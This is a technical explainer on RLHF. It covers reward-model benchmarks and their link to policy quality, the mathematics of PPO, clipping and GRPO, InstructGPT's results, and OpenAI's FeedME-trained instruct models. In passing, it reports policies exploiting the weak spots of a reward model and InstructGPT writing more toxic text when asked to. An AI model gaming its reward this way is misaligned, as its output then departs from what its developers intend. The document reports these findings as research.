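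A benchmark is useful if it saves developers from training a policy with every candidate reward model. There is good evidence that benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance when it only has to choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven tests, then used each of 113 reward models to select one answer per question. Reward models with higher scores on RewardBench 2 selected better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same pattern for code and mathematics with a different language model.

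Training a policy gives less clear results. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version that its developers had trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about as well as the DPO version, and the best policy scored slightly higher. Only the weakest reward models produced clearly worse policies.

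Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy started from Tülu 3. Both starting models were trained from the same pretrained model, but in different ways. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO also did worse, though the effect was smaller. The experiment doesn't show why a shared starting model matters so much, but a reward model may score text most reliably when the text resembles what its own starting model would generate.

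Frick and colleagues ran a more realistic test with people as the final judges. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to every prompt with one chosen at random from the ranking, then trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The scores below work like chess ratings and have a margin of error of about 10 points.

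| Reward model that chose the pairs | Parameters (billions) | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | 1189 |
| None (the original model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 | 1173 |
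| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy. The best policy scored 38 points above the original, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

All nine reward models had done well on the original RewardBench, but those with higher scores tended to do worse on the Arena. The best predictor of the Arena result was accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their full evaluation, which includes the other measures, and the final ranking. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average score did, perhaps because the policy learns to exploit whatever the reward model judges badly.

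Nine models are too few to settle the matter, and the set-up favours this conclusion. Arena users supplied most of the training prompts, the benchmark votes and the votes on the finished policies, so one would expect accuracy on Arena votes to predict success on the Arena. The two Athene reward models at the top also came from a team that included Frick and several of his co-authors. The negative result for RewardBench is harder to attribute to the set-up, although it applies only to models that were already near the top.

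Accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, but PPO also uses the size of the gaps between their scores. Noam Razin and others, cited by Malik and colleagues, found that the result of training also depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores over a policy's responses. A reward model could rank nearly every pair correctly and still give the policy little to learn from if it scores all the responses almost alike.

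Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs a decent benchmark score for reinforcement learning to work well, but that such a score doesn't guarantee good results. They advise developers to train their own reward model with the data and settings of the best one on the leaderboard, starting from the language model they intend to improve.

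## Optimising the language model with PPO

Once the reward model is ready, developers optimise the policy against it. They maximise the average score minus the KL penalty:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β E[ KL(π ‖ ρ) ]

Here E means the average over the training prompts x and the policy's responses y. As before, r is the score, π the policy, ρ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The penalised reward for a single response is r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

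Suppose the reward model scores a response 2.0, the log ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's is 15 nats, and β is 0.02, the value that Ouyang and colleagues used. The penalty is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, so the penalised reward is 1.7. A log ratio of 15 nats means that the policy is about 3.3 million times as likely as the reference model to write this exact response. Because the ratios for each token multiply, a 200-token response reaches this total if the policy gives each token a probability about 8% higher than the reference model does.

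The formula for the best possible policy shows how weak this penalty is. In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it appears as

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.02, if one response scores just 0.1 points more than another, the best policy multiplies its relative probability by exp(5), or about 148. A policy that reached this optimum would put nearly all its probability on a few top-scoring responses. InstructGPT's policies trained on only 256,000 responses, so the limited length of the run probably held them back as well as the penalty.

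Ouyang and colleagues also tried other values of β and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with β at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. According to Lambert, early implementations adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but most now leave it fixed.

### How a score changes the model

In supervised fine-tuning, the target text is fixed, so a program can calculate directly how to change each parameter to make that text more probable. A reward provides no target text, and a program can't differentiate through the policy's random choice of tokens.

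Policy-gradient methods solve this problem by changing the probability of each response. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y|x) R(y) over all possible responses, where R is the penalised reward. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇π equals π × ∇ ln π, the gradient of the average reward is

∇E[R] = E[ R(y) ∇ ln π(y|x) ]

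This gradient is an average over the policy's responses, so developers can estimate it from a sample. Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, scaled by its reward.

The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 11 and B with a reward of 10, and one parameter controls the choice between them. When the two are equally likely, a small increase in the parameter raises ln π(A) by half that amount and lowers ln π(B) by half. Drawing A gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and drawing B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average, 0.25, is correct, but both estimates are at least 20 times too large in magnitude, and the one from B has the wrong sign.

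Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards solves the problem. A's reward becomes 0.5 and B's becomes −0.5, so the estimate is 0.25 whichever one the policy draws. The subtracted number is called a baseline. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a good one removes much of the noise. The advantage is how much better an outcome is than what the policy could expect from that point. PPO and the simpler methods that followed it differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update.

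### One iteration of PPO

PPO was already well established in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had used it to train OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. For language models, each iteration starts with a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The policy generates one response to each prompt, and the program records the probability of each token the policy chose.

The reward model then scores each finished response. Responses that hit the length limit need separate treatment because the reward model may score incomplete text unpredictably. Lambert handles this by scoring only responses that end with an end-of-text marker and giving the others a fixed penalty.

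Next, the program calculates each token's KL penalty, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the reference model's. It subtracts the penalty from that token's reward and adds the reward model's score to the last token's reward. The rewards sum to the same penalised reward as before, but PPO now receives each part of the penalty at the token where it arose.

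A value model then predicts the reward still to come at each point in a response, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Like the reward model, it is a language model that outputs a single number. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the reward that followed, including the token's own penalty, minus the value model's prediction. The table uses invented predictions for the response that scored 2.0.

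| Position in the response | KL penalty from here on | Reward from here on | Value model's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.30 | 1.70 | 1.40 | +0.30 |
| Halfway | 0.12 | 1.88 | 1.80 | +0.08 |
| Last token | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.10 | −0.11 |

The response as a whole did better than the value model predicted, so the update makes its first token more probable. By the last token, the value model's prediction was slightly higher than what the response received, so the update makes that token slightly less probable.

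This simple estimate is noisy because it includes the effects of everything the policy wrote afterwards. A one-step estimate instead adds the value model's next prediction to the token's own reward and subtracts the current prediction. This gives credit to the token at which the prediction rose, but its accuracy depends on the value model. The InstructGPT team used generalised advantage estimation, which blends the two estimates. A setting controls the mix, from 0 for the one-step estimate to 1 for the full outcome. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common choice for language models.

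Finally, the program updates the policy using these advantages and trains the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that followed. It then discards the responses and starts the next iteration with a new batch. The InstructGPT runs took about 500 iterations, with 512 responses per batch. They used about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times.

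### Clipping the updates

Generating responses is slow, so developers usually take several update steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. A large step based on old responses could damage the policy, and the damaged policy would then write the next batch. PPO limits this risk by clipping. For each token, it maximises

min( qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

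where A is the advantage, q is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and clip keeps q within the stated range. InstructGPT used 0.2 for ε.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it, and its advantage is +0.3. Raising its probability to 0.36 makes the ratio q equal to 1.2 and the objective equal to 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. If the probability rises further, to 0.45, the objective stays at 0.36, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. For a token with the same starting probability but a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero when its probability falls below 0.24. Clipping does not prevent PPO from reversing a change in the wrong direction. If earlier steps had lowered the first token's probability to 0.20, PPO would use the full, unclipped gradient to raise it again.

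Even with clipping, a token's probability ratio can move outside the clipping range, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token can affect another. Clipping compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can still move a long way over hundreds of iterations. The KL penalty discourages this drift because it measures divergence from a reference model that never changes.

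The InstructGPT runs split each batch into eight groups of 64 responses and took one step on each group. Clipping could therefore only have an effect from the second group onwards, after earlier steps had changed the policy.

### Why PPO needs four models

A PPO run keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The reference model must process every response because the KL penalty depends on the probability it assigns to each token. The policy and value model take up extra memory because training them requires storing gradients and a running record of past updates for each parameter.

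The InstructGPT team used 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so a model with 175 billion parameters took 350 GB. The largest policy and its reference model together took 700 GB, and the reward and value models, with 6 billion parameters each, added only 24 GB. If all four models had been as large as that policy, they would have needed 1,400 GB, before counting the extra memory for training.

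### Repairing losses on public benchmarks

Early PPO runs made the models worse at some tasks GPT-3 did well, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a large drop in performance would lead people to use more capable models without this training.

Their remedy was PPO-ptx, which mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. It adds a third term to the objective:

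E[ r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) ] + γ E[ ln π(z) ]

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ sets the strength of the new term. For every response the policy wrote, the team also trained it on eight pretraining passages, with γ at 27.8. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the PPO-ptx models unless it says otherwise.

The table shows scores out of 100 for models with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher is better.

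| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose a sensible ending | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx recovered all or most of the lost performance on these tests, but it recovered less when the prompt gave no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of that loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the pretraining term did little to reverse it. Longer training could also undo the recovery. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 512,000 responses instead of 256,000, its scores on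 DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

A simpler remedy would be to raise β, which holds the policy closer to the original model. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretrained GPT-3 as the reference model and no pretraining term. Even at β = 2.0, 100 times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. At that setting, the 15-nat response from earlier would have a penalty of 30 points, far more than its score of 2.0.

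The researchers concluded that the pretraining data itself was essential. This makes sense because the KL penalty applies only to responses the policy writes to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain how the model handles other text, such as a list of solved reading-comprehension questions. Pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text. The pretraining term also reduced the reward on held-out prompts, but people's ratings hardly changed with the exact value of γ.

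### What InstructGPT achieved

The main test used prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Labellers compared the models' responses with those of a 175-billion-parameter supervised model and rated each response from 1 to 7.

Labellers ranked GPT-3 lowest. It did better with a prefix, which is text placed before the prompt to show the model how to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and the team kept the one with the highest reward model score. The supervised models did better still, and the PPO models did best. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to labellers' preferences.

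| Comparison | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 with the prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT against the supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% |

Labellers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers inferred that, for their customers' requests, further training was a better use of money than building a larger model.

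The test prompts came from users of InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

The 73.4% win rate over the supervised model reflects the combined benefit of comparisons and PPO, so it doesn't isolate PPO's contribution. The PPO model learned from rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the supervised model did not. The supervised model also trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, while the PPO run started from a model trained on them for two epochs, mixed with 10% pretraining data. A fairer test of PPO would compare it with another method trained on the same comparisons.

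The models also made up fewer facts. In tasks where the prompt contains all the information needed, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the prompt 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The team tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that includes some about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With the standard prompt, an automatic judge rated 69% of the largest InstructGPT model's answers both true and informative, compared with 25% of GPT-3's. The exception was the smallest PPO-ptx model, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

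The team found no improvement in bias from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. It gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. A score of 1 means an even split and 0 means certainty. On one set of pairs, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On another, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on both sets, which by this measure means more bias. The measure shows how strongly a model favoured one sentence, but not whether that sentence was the stereotypical one.

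InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, and about as many when it gave no such instruction. When the prompt asked for offensive text, InstructGPT produced more toxic responses than GPT-3. One would expect this pattern from training that rewards helpfulness to users, including those with bad intentions.

InstructGPT also accepted false assumptions in questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before noting that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspect that their training prompts contained too few such questions.

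### What the training cost

Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, a small fraction of what pretraining used but about 12 times as much as supervised fine-tuning.

The pretraining term may account for about half of the 60, because Ouyang and colleagues say it doubled the training time. They considered using four times as many pretraining passages, which seemed to improve people's ratings in early experiments, but training would have taken several times as long.

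These figures cover single training runs. A developer also pays for labelling and for experiments to find good settings, although the team says the total, including experimental runs, was still a fraction of what GPT-3 cost to train.

### Why PPO is difficult to run

PPO training can fail if some of its settings are badly chosen. The InstructGPT team tried learning rates, which set the size of each update, across a tenfold range on the two smaller models. Without the pretraining term, every run diverged, meaning that training became unstable, if its rate was more than about three times the lowest one. The pretraining term made the models less sensitive to the learning rate. At 175 billion parameters, each run took so much compute that the team tried only two rates.

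The value model can also cause problems. Its predictions have to keep up with a policy that changes at every iteration, and poor predictions mean the policy is trained on misleading advantage estimates. How the value model is initialised can have a large effect on the result. OpenAI started from the reward model, but some developers start from the supervised model with a new output layer. Lambert notes that research hasn't established best practice for training value models from language models.

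Developers must also decide whether to rescale the rewards or advantages, and how to combine the losses from individual tokens. If they average the loss within each response, a token in a 100-token response has four times as much influence as a token in a 400-token response. If they average over all tokens in the batch, each token counts equally, but long responses have more influence overall. Either choice can affect how long the policy's answers become. Popular open-source tools differ on many of these points, so two PPO implementations may give different results.

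Larger training systems often generate responses on one group of machines and update the policy on another, so that neither group sits idle waiting for the other. The responses then come from a slightly out-of-date policy. Even with identical parameters, the two groups may calculate slightly different probabilities because they run different software. Many systems correct for this by multiplying each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, and cap the ratio so that a few tokens can't dominate the update. One open-source tool caps it at 2.

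### Simpler methods without a value model

Several later methods remove the value model, which saves memory and avoids the problem of training it. They go back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that dates from 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for each response by its reward minus a baseline:

(R(y) − b) ∇ ln π(y|x)

The baseline b can be as simple as the average reward of recent responses. However, reward-model scores aren't comparable between prompts, so an average over many prompts can be a poor baseline for any one of them.

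REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. The policy writes K responses to the same prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

A_k = R_k − (1 / (K − 1)) × (sum of the other K − 1 rewards)

RLOO's baseline leaves out the response's own reward because a baseline that depended on the response would bias the gradient. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued for returning to REINFORCE-style methods for RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO as an unbiased advantage estimator that needs less memory than PPO.

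Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also compares responses to the same prompt, but divides by how widely their rewards vary:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. It usually puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss, whereas PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward.

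For example, suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt. Their rewards have the same pattern in a wide case and a narrow case, but are 100 times closer together in the narrow case.

| Response | Wide rewards | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Narrow rewards | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.33 | +1.41 | 1.020 | +0.013 | +1.41 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.010 | 0 | 0 |
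| C | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.71 | 1.005 | −0.007 | −0.71 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.71 | 1.005 | −0.007 | −0.71 |

In the narrow case, RLOO barely changes the policy, but GRPO updates it as strongly as in the wide case. This is a concern when the rewards come from preferences, because a gap of 0.015 could easily be an error in the reward model. It corresponds to a predicted probability of only 50.4% that people prefer A to D. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its advantages match RLOO's up to a constant factor. Lambert points out that the division can also help, for instance when only one of many attempts at a hard problem succeeds and the policy needs to learn from it.

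| Method | Baseline | Value model | Clipping | Advantage within a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Often an average of rewards | No | No | Same for every token |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses to the prompt | No | No | Same for every token |
| GRPO | Average of all responses to the prompt | No | Yes | Same for every token |
| PPO | Value model's prediction | Yes | Yes | Different for each token |

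RLOO and GRPO are simpler than PPO, but they give every token in a response the same advantage. If a response is excellent except for one false sentence, that sentence gets the same advantage as the rest, whereas PPO with a good value model could lower the probability of that sentence alone. RLOO and GRPO also need several responses to each prompt, so a batch of 512 responses with four per prompt covers only 128 prompts.

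DeepSeek tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO raised the model's scores on four mathematics tests by four to six points, although this extra training used questions from only two datasets. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the model beyond supervised training alone, but it doesn't show that GRPO does better than PPO.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the data. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that most studies comparing these methods used existing datasets for training and existing benchmarks for testing. The method that performs best under those conditions may not do so with a developer's own prompts and reward model.

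### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

GRPO and its variants are especially popular when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. GRPO works equally well with scores from a reward model trained on preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* says that GRPO doesn't require an estimated reward model, which is true when a program supplies the reward.

In published work, PPO is still used when the reward comes from preferences, but it is no longer the automatic choice. According to *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, NVIDIA's Llama3-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a general assistant model from 2024, was trained with RLOO, and DeepSeek-R1 was trained with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 is best known for its reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about training on preferences. Malik and colleagues used PPO in 2025 to test reward models fitted to preferences, and Pan and colleagues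 used GRPO in 2026 to test reward models trained on noisy safety labels.

The methods have also become less distinct, since developers can combine RLOO's baseline with PPO's clipping or use GRPO's advantages without clipping. Many developers who train on checkable answers have dropped the KL penalty, but it remains more important with a learned reward model.

The ratio between a token's new and old probabilities can be unstable in very large models, especially mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Two newer methods address this. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole response, using an average over its tokens. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits how much the ratio can affect the update but lets every token contribute, whereas PPO's clipping can stop a token from contributing at all.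 Lambert expects both methods to matter less in small experiments.

Lambert also says that developers can tune many of these algorithms for a given task, and that the data matters most for successful training.

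## How the first deployed instruct models were trained

For most of 2022, OpenAI's customers used instruct models trained by supervised fine-tuning, not the PPO models described in the InstructGPT paper. Many researchers learned this only near the end of the year, after drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning from how these models behaved.

### What OpenAI disclosed about each model

In *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Long Ouyang describes how the project started. His team had studied human feedback as a research topic, and as OpenAI prepared to launch its API, a colleague suggested building a more user-friendly way to interact with the models. Getting the original GPT-3 to behave reliably enough for a commercial product took a surprising amount of work, and sometimes customers couldn't manage it at all.

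OpenAI deployed an early version of InstructGPT in January 2021. Ouyang and colleagues state that they trained the early versions only on a subset of their demonstrations. The deployed model was probably davinci-instruct-beta, which people who followed the releases recall as the name of the first instruct model.

In January 2022, OpenAI made newer InstructGPT models the default on its API. In a footnote, it said it had trained them with a "slightly different" method on the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, and that it would describe the method in a forthcoming publication. It does not seem to have published that description. In late 2022, OpenAI gave the training method in a single line on a page of its website called the model index for researchers. It later took down the page, which now survives only in an archived copy and in quotations.

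| Model | Available | Training method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early InstructGPT, probably davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | InstructGPT paper; the name comes from later recollections |
| text-davinci-001, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 | Probably by January 2022 | FeedME | Archived model index |
| text-davinci-002 | By March 2022 | FeedME | Archived model index; a copy of OpenAI's 2023 models page |
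| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | PPO against a reward model | Archived model index; Scale AI's account |

The evidence is strongest for the last two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's models page from June 2023, describes text-davinci-002 as similar in ability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, has mentioned an instruct model trained with reinforcement learning that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT, which fits text-davinci-003. The footnote from January 2022 is weaker evidence about text-davinci-002, because that model seems to have come out later.

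The index also showed that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came from a newer pretrained model, GPT-3.5, whereas text-davinci-001 came from GPT-3. The name GPT-3.5 had not been public until then, so anyone who had compared text-davinci-002 with the original davinci model had unknowingly compared models with different pretrained bases.

Some articles from 2022 shorten text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002". According to OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, that name now refers to a base model with no instruction training, which replaced the GPT-3 base models.

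### How FeedME works

FeedME needs human ratings of individual responses, which OpenAI already had from InstructGPT's labellers. The method has four steps.

1. Labellers write demonstrations, as they would for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. Existing models respond to prompts, and labellers rate the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7.
3. Developers keep the responses with a rating of 7 and discard the rest.
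4. Developers fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and the remaining responses together.

FeedME uses much less of the labellers' work than a reward model does. Suppose a labeller rates six responses to one prompt 7, 6, 6, 4, 2 and 1. A reward model can learn from the 14 pairs with different ratings, but FeedME keeps only the response rated 7. It discards a response that lost one mark for a clumsy sentence just as it discards one that gave dangerous advice. The model therefore gets no direct signal to avoid bad responses. They become less probable only because the model's probabilities must add up to one, so raising some lowers others.

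Discarding everything below 7 probably also leaves a larger share of easy prompts in the data. If answers to difficult legal questions rarely score 7 or higher, few will remain, and the model will have to learn to answer such questions mainly from demonstrations.

FeedME avoids several of PPO's difficulties because it has no reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit, no value model to train and no KL penalty to tune. It uses supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts that people have approved, so the model can't drift towards strange text that scores well. The model can still copy a labeller's mistake, since a false answer rated 7 has as much influence as a true one with the same rating.

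With enough data, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of the responses it was given. If μ(y|x) is the probability that the earlier models gave to a response and s(y|x) is the chance that a labeller rates it 7, the new model's probability is

π(y|x) = μ(y|x) s(y|x) / S(x)

where S(x) is the overall chance that a response to the prompt earns a 7. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Labellers give A a 7 on 20% of occasions, B on 60% and C never. The table leaves out demonstrations and shows what happens if developers repeat the process, using the new model to write the next set of responses.

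| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Chance of a 7 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0.90 |
| After one round | 40% | 60% | 0% | 44% | 0.67 |
| After two rounds | 18% | 82% | 0% | 53% | 0.47 |

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. One round doubles the probability of B, the best response, but still leaves A at 40%. PPO with no KL penalty and a perfect reward model would continue until the model always wrote B, which 60% of the time would earn a 7.

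### Whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning

When OpenAI published the index, researchers disagreed about whether this method was reinforcement learning. Suppose REINFORCE gives a reward of 1 to a response that earns a 7 and 0 to any other, with no baseline. Its average update is then E[ s(y|x) ∇ ln π(y|x) ]. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses that earned a 7 gives the same first update, up to a constant factor. For this reason, some researchers call repeated rounds of rating and imitation a type of reinforcement learning.

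The two methods differ after the first update. REINFORCE samples new responses from the updated policy, so the rewards keep affecting which responses are sampled next, while supervised fine-tuning continues with the same fixed set. Other researchers therefore consider FeedME a form of imitation. OpenAI used the narrower meaning in both the index and its 2023 models page, where it contrasted supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

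The answer also depends on which models wrote the responses. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, told a researcher that the responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those models. They may have included models trained only on demonstrations, earlier FeedME models and PPO models.

PPO models wrote some of the responses that labellers ranked for InstructGPT. If the deployed models learned from the same data, PPO models probably wrote a few of the responses rated 7. FeedME could then have passed on some tendencies from reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to train the final model.

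### Why OpenAI chose it

No one at OpenAI seems to have explained publicly why it deployed FeedME models instead of PPO models in early 2022. Two plausible reasons are that PPO takes much more computing than supervised fine-tuning and that its runs can diverge. Lack of time is a less convincing reason, because by January 2022 OpenAI had working PPO models with 175 billion parameters and was publishing their results.

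Doubts about whether RLHF would work in products are also a weak explanation. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that the 2020 summarisation work had refined RLHF until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe eventually led. But summarising is a much narrower task than answering customers' requests, so the team may still have found problems when it tried RLHF on the API's models.

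According to Andresen, Ouyang said that his team still used supervised learning as a tool but that it was "just not the main one". The article appeared ten days before the release of text-davinci-003, when every instruct model on the API with a documented training method had been trained with supervised learning. Ouyang may have been thinking of the team's research, where reinforcement learning was already the main method.

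In the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that a developer with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of fine-tuning on human-written data, because it is hard to fit a model perfectly to such data even when the quality is very high. Without reinforcement learning, he said, the developer would need several rounds, with people editing the model's responses each time, which "looks a bit more like RL".

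This helps explain why FeedME might improve on demonstrations alone. A response a similar model has already written is likely to be within the new model's abilities, whereas a labeller's answer may rely on knowledge the model lacks. But Schulman was describing edited responses, not ones filtered by labellers' ratings, and he didn't mention FeedME. He also said OpenAI used reinforcement learning for ChatGPT.

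### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Customers could use both of these models, and comparing them looks like a natural test of what reinforcement learning adds to supervised fine-tuning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares them on several tasks. Scale AI had an interest in the result, because it supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was promoting its own software for testing language models.

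| Task | Sample | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort reviews into positive, negative and neutral, with four worked examples | 250 reviews | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| Sort the same reviews with no examples | 250 reviews | Well below its score with examples | More than 30% higher than text-davinci-002 |
| Summarise the opening of an encyclopedia article in one sentence | From a test on 60 articles | 23 words on average | 42 words on average |

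The difference with four examples is 11 reviews, which could be chance. The difference with no examples is much larger and more relevant to following instructions, because customers often type a request without examples. Scale's reviewers also preferred text-davinci-003's explanations of its answers about 75% of the time in a sample of 100, even though text-davinci-002 had the advantage of a worked example. When asked for poems, text-davinci-003 was much better at rhyme and metre.

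Given the same prompts, text-davinci-003 wrote summaries about 65% longer than the older model's. Scale found the extra text usually informative but the summaries wordy, and recommended the older model for customers who wanted short answers. Reinforcement learning against human preferences could well cause this wordiness. Schulman told Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, that people's preference for longer answers can make a model very verbose unless the instructions tell raters to reward brevity. But supervised fine-tuning on long responses would also make a model verbose, and Scale's test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

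Some customers noticed less of a difference. One who had used the API most working days for about a year found a large improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002, but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training algorithm. OpenAI warned in the index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data. The data for text-davinci-003 may have been larger or cleaner than the data for a model released eight months earlier, or just different. The starting points may also have differed. According to *GPT is something really wide*, a second-hand account, OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by training text-davinci-002 further with PPO. If so, the comparison measures what PPO adds after FeedME, not whether PPO works better than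 FeedME.

Schulman's memories of ChatGPT show how much the data can matter. ChatGPT and the instruct model released just before it were both trained with reinforcement learning, but he told Patel that the instruct model was good at writing and poetry and weaker on facts and on knowing its own limits. He attributed part of the difference between instruct and chat models to the labellers' task. Labellers found it hard to say what completing a text helpfully meant, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful assistant should behave in a conversation.

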